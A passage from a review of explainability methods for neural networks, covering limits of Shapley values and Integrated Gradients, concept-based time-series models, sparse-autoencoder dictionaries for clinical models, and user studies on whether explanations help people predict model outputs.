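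The general result needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that behave in any of the ways under consideration near the current input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Purely linear models do not, and for them the scores correctly show how the output responds.

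Under these assumptions, a model exists for every combination of score and local behaviour. Suppose a user decides from the score alone whether the output is rising or falling. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model, and q the lowest for any falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q cannot exceed 1, which is the value a coin toss achieves with p and q both equal to 0.5.

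This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked whether the scores showed the direction in which the output changed and which inputs had a large effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorems do not cover, were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include time series.

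Among the methods for time series, the theorems cover exact Shapley values for single cells. They do not cover plain occlusion or TIMING, because neither is complete, but these two methods may still answer the question incorrectly.

The theorems rule out a common inference from Shapley values, that a positive score means a higher input would raise the output. The values can still correctly divide credit relative to a baseline. RETAIN's contributions can be misread in the same way, since a code can have a positive contribution even when its presence lowers the predicted risk. An additive network with plotted curves is better for this purpose, because a user can see from the curve whether increasing the input from its current reading would raise or lower the output.

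Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend changing the input many times and recording the outputs. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect a relevant effect more than 90 per cent of the time with no false positives, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. This is also a post-hoc method, so the theorems do not support a general preference for built-in explanations.

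### Explanations in the user's terms

De Felice and colleagues argue that both sides are addressing the wrong problem. Attention weights and post-hoc scores describe the network's computation, while experts reason about a patient or a machine. A clinician may struggle to interpret "timestep 47" but can work with "onset of tachycardia", the start of an abnormally fast heartbeat. De Felice and colleagues want networks whose internal variables correspond to such concepts and keep their meaning over time, a property they call semantic alignment.

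*Before the Clinic* (2025) supports part of this view. It cites research in which intensive-care clinicians wanted to see the change in a patient's state that led to a prediction, such as a six-hour decline in consciousness. But it reports that clinicians also expect to see which features drove an individual patient's risk score, so they have a use for attributions.

De Felice and colleagues illustrate their blueprint with a network that predicts equipment failure from temperature readings:

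1. **Encoding.** The network computes whether the machine is overheating and how much thermal stress has accumulated.
2. **Propagation.** It forecasts the next level of thermal stress from the current one, and wear from thermal stress. The engineer can restrict these relationships, for instance by requiring that more stress never reduces wear.
3. **Decoding.** A linear layer predicts failure from overheating, stress and wear.

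The training loss has three parts:

loss = α · (prediction error) + β · (error in current concepts) + γ · (error in future concepts).

Without the last part, a variable called "thermal stress" could gradually come to represent something else as the network carries it forward. If the concepts keep their meaning, an engineer who spots a wrong stress value can correct it, and the network will update all later values.

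The main difficulty is labelling, since someone has to supply the true concept values for training. Hourly labels for three concepts over 48 hours come to 144 per patient, or 144,000 for a thousand patients. De Felice and colleagues suggest labelling only some time steps, using logical constraints between concepts, or having language models propose and label the concepts. Labelling every sixth hour would reduce the total to 24,000. Automatic labels contain errors, though, and the network would learn to reproduce them.

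They answer three other objections:

- **Post-hoc explanations are enough.** They reply that users still have to translate the scores into their own concepts, with no guarantee that a translation exists. They also cite randomisation checks and the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues as evidence that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee faithfulness. This goes too far, because the theorems cover only complete and linear methods.
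- **A transparent computation is enough.** They accept this only when the inputs are already the concepts that experts use. Wind speed and air pressure arguably are, so the proposal offers less for weather data than for heart recordings.
- **Concepts reduce accuracy.** They consider this overstated, because an extra path through the network can carry whatever the concepts miss. But information can then bypass the concepts, and they acknowledge that controlling this leakage in time series is an open problem. If most of the prediction travels along the extra path, the concepts explain little of it.

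Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, challenge the idea that concepts have to be built in. They leave a trained network unchanged and learn a dictionary of recurring patterns in its internal vectors, each defined by a few variables and one or more stretches of time. A language model names the patterns from examples, and a separate selector picks the ones that matter for each prediction. The method needs no concept labels. On four of the five networks tested, the inputs it selected had the highest deletion scores of the methods compared. However, Yeo and colleagues trained the selector to find patterns whose removal changes the prediction, so the deletion test favors the method. De Felice and colleagues would object that nothing forces the patterns to match clinical concepts.

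### Tests with people

Four clinicians judged the dictionary of Yeo and colleagues clinically plausible, and its concept-level explanations did better than those from other methods in evaluations by clinicians and a language model. These judgements are little evidence of faithfulness, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people cannot assess by looking at an explanation.

In a stricter test, people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests with 32 trained students, using film reviews and census records from which a model predicted income. The students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new ones. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test. In a second version, they predicted how the model would respond to an altered input. The explanation methods included LIME and a built-in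 design, a network that classifies each case by its similarity to a learned example.

LIME improved accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. The built-in design improved accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, from an average of about 63 per cent. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points. These improvements were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

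Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested built-in transparency on a much larger scale, with 3,800 people in four randomised experiments. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients as well as its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

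People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The last test case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who did not. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from it. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst at predicting the model's output, so charts with dozens of importance scores may also make a model's output harder to predict.

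These experiments did not include post-hoc explanations and, like Hase and Bansal's, did not use time series. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) applied similar prediction tests to time series from a classroom simulation, but the tests evaluated models that divide a series into periods. *INSIGHTS* interviewed three intensive-care clinicians, using open questions about a heart-rate predictor, but did not measure how well they could predict its output.

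Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays using a black-box system. Adding post-hoc maps of the important regions raised the radiologists' accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which post-hoc explanations increased over-reliance or made joint decisions worse.

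An explanation can clearly improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.
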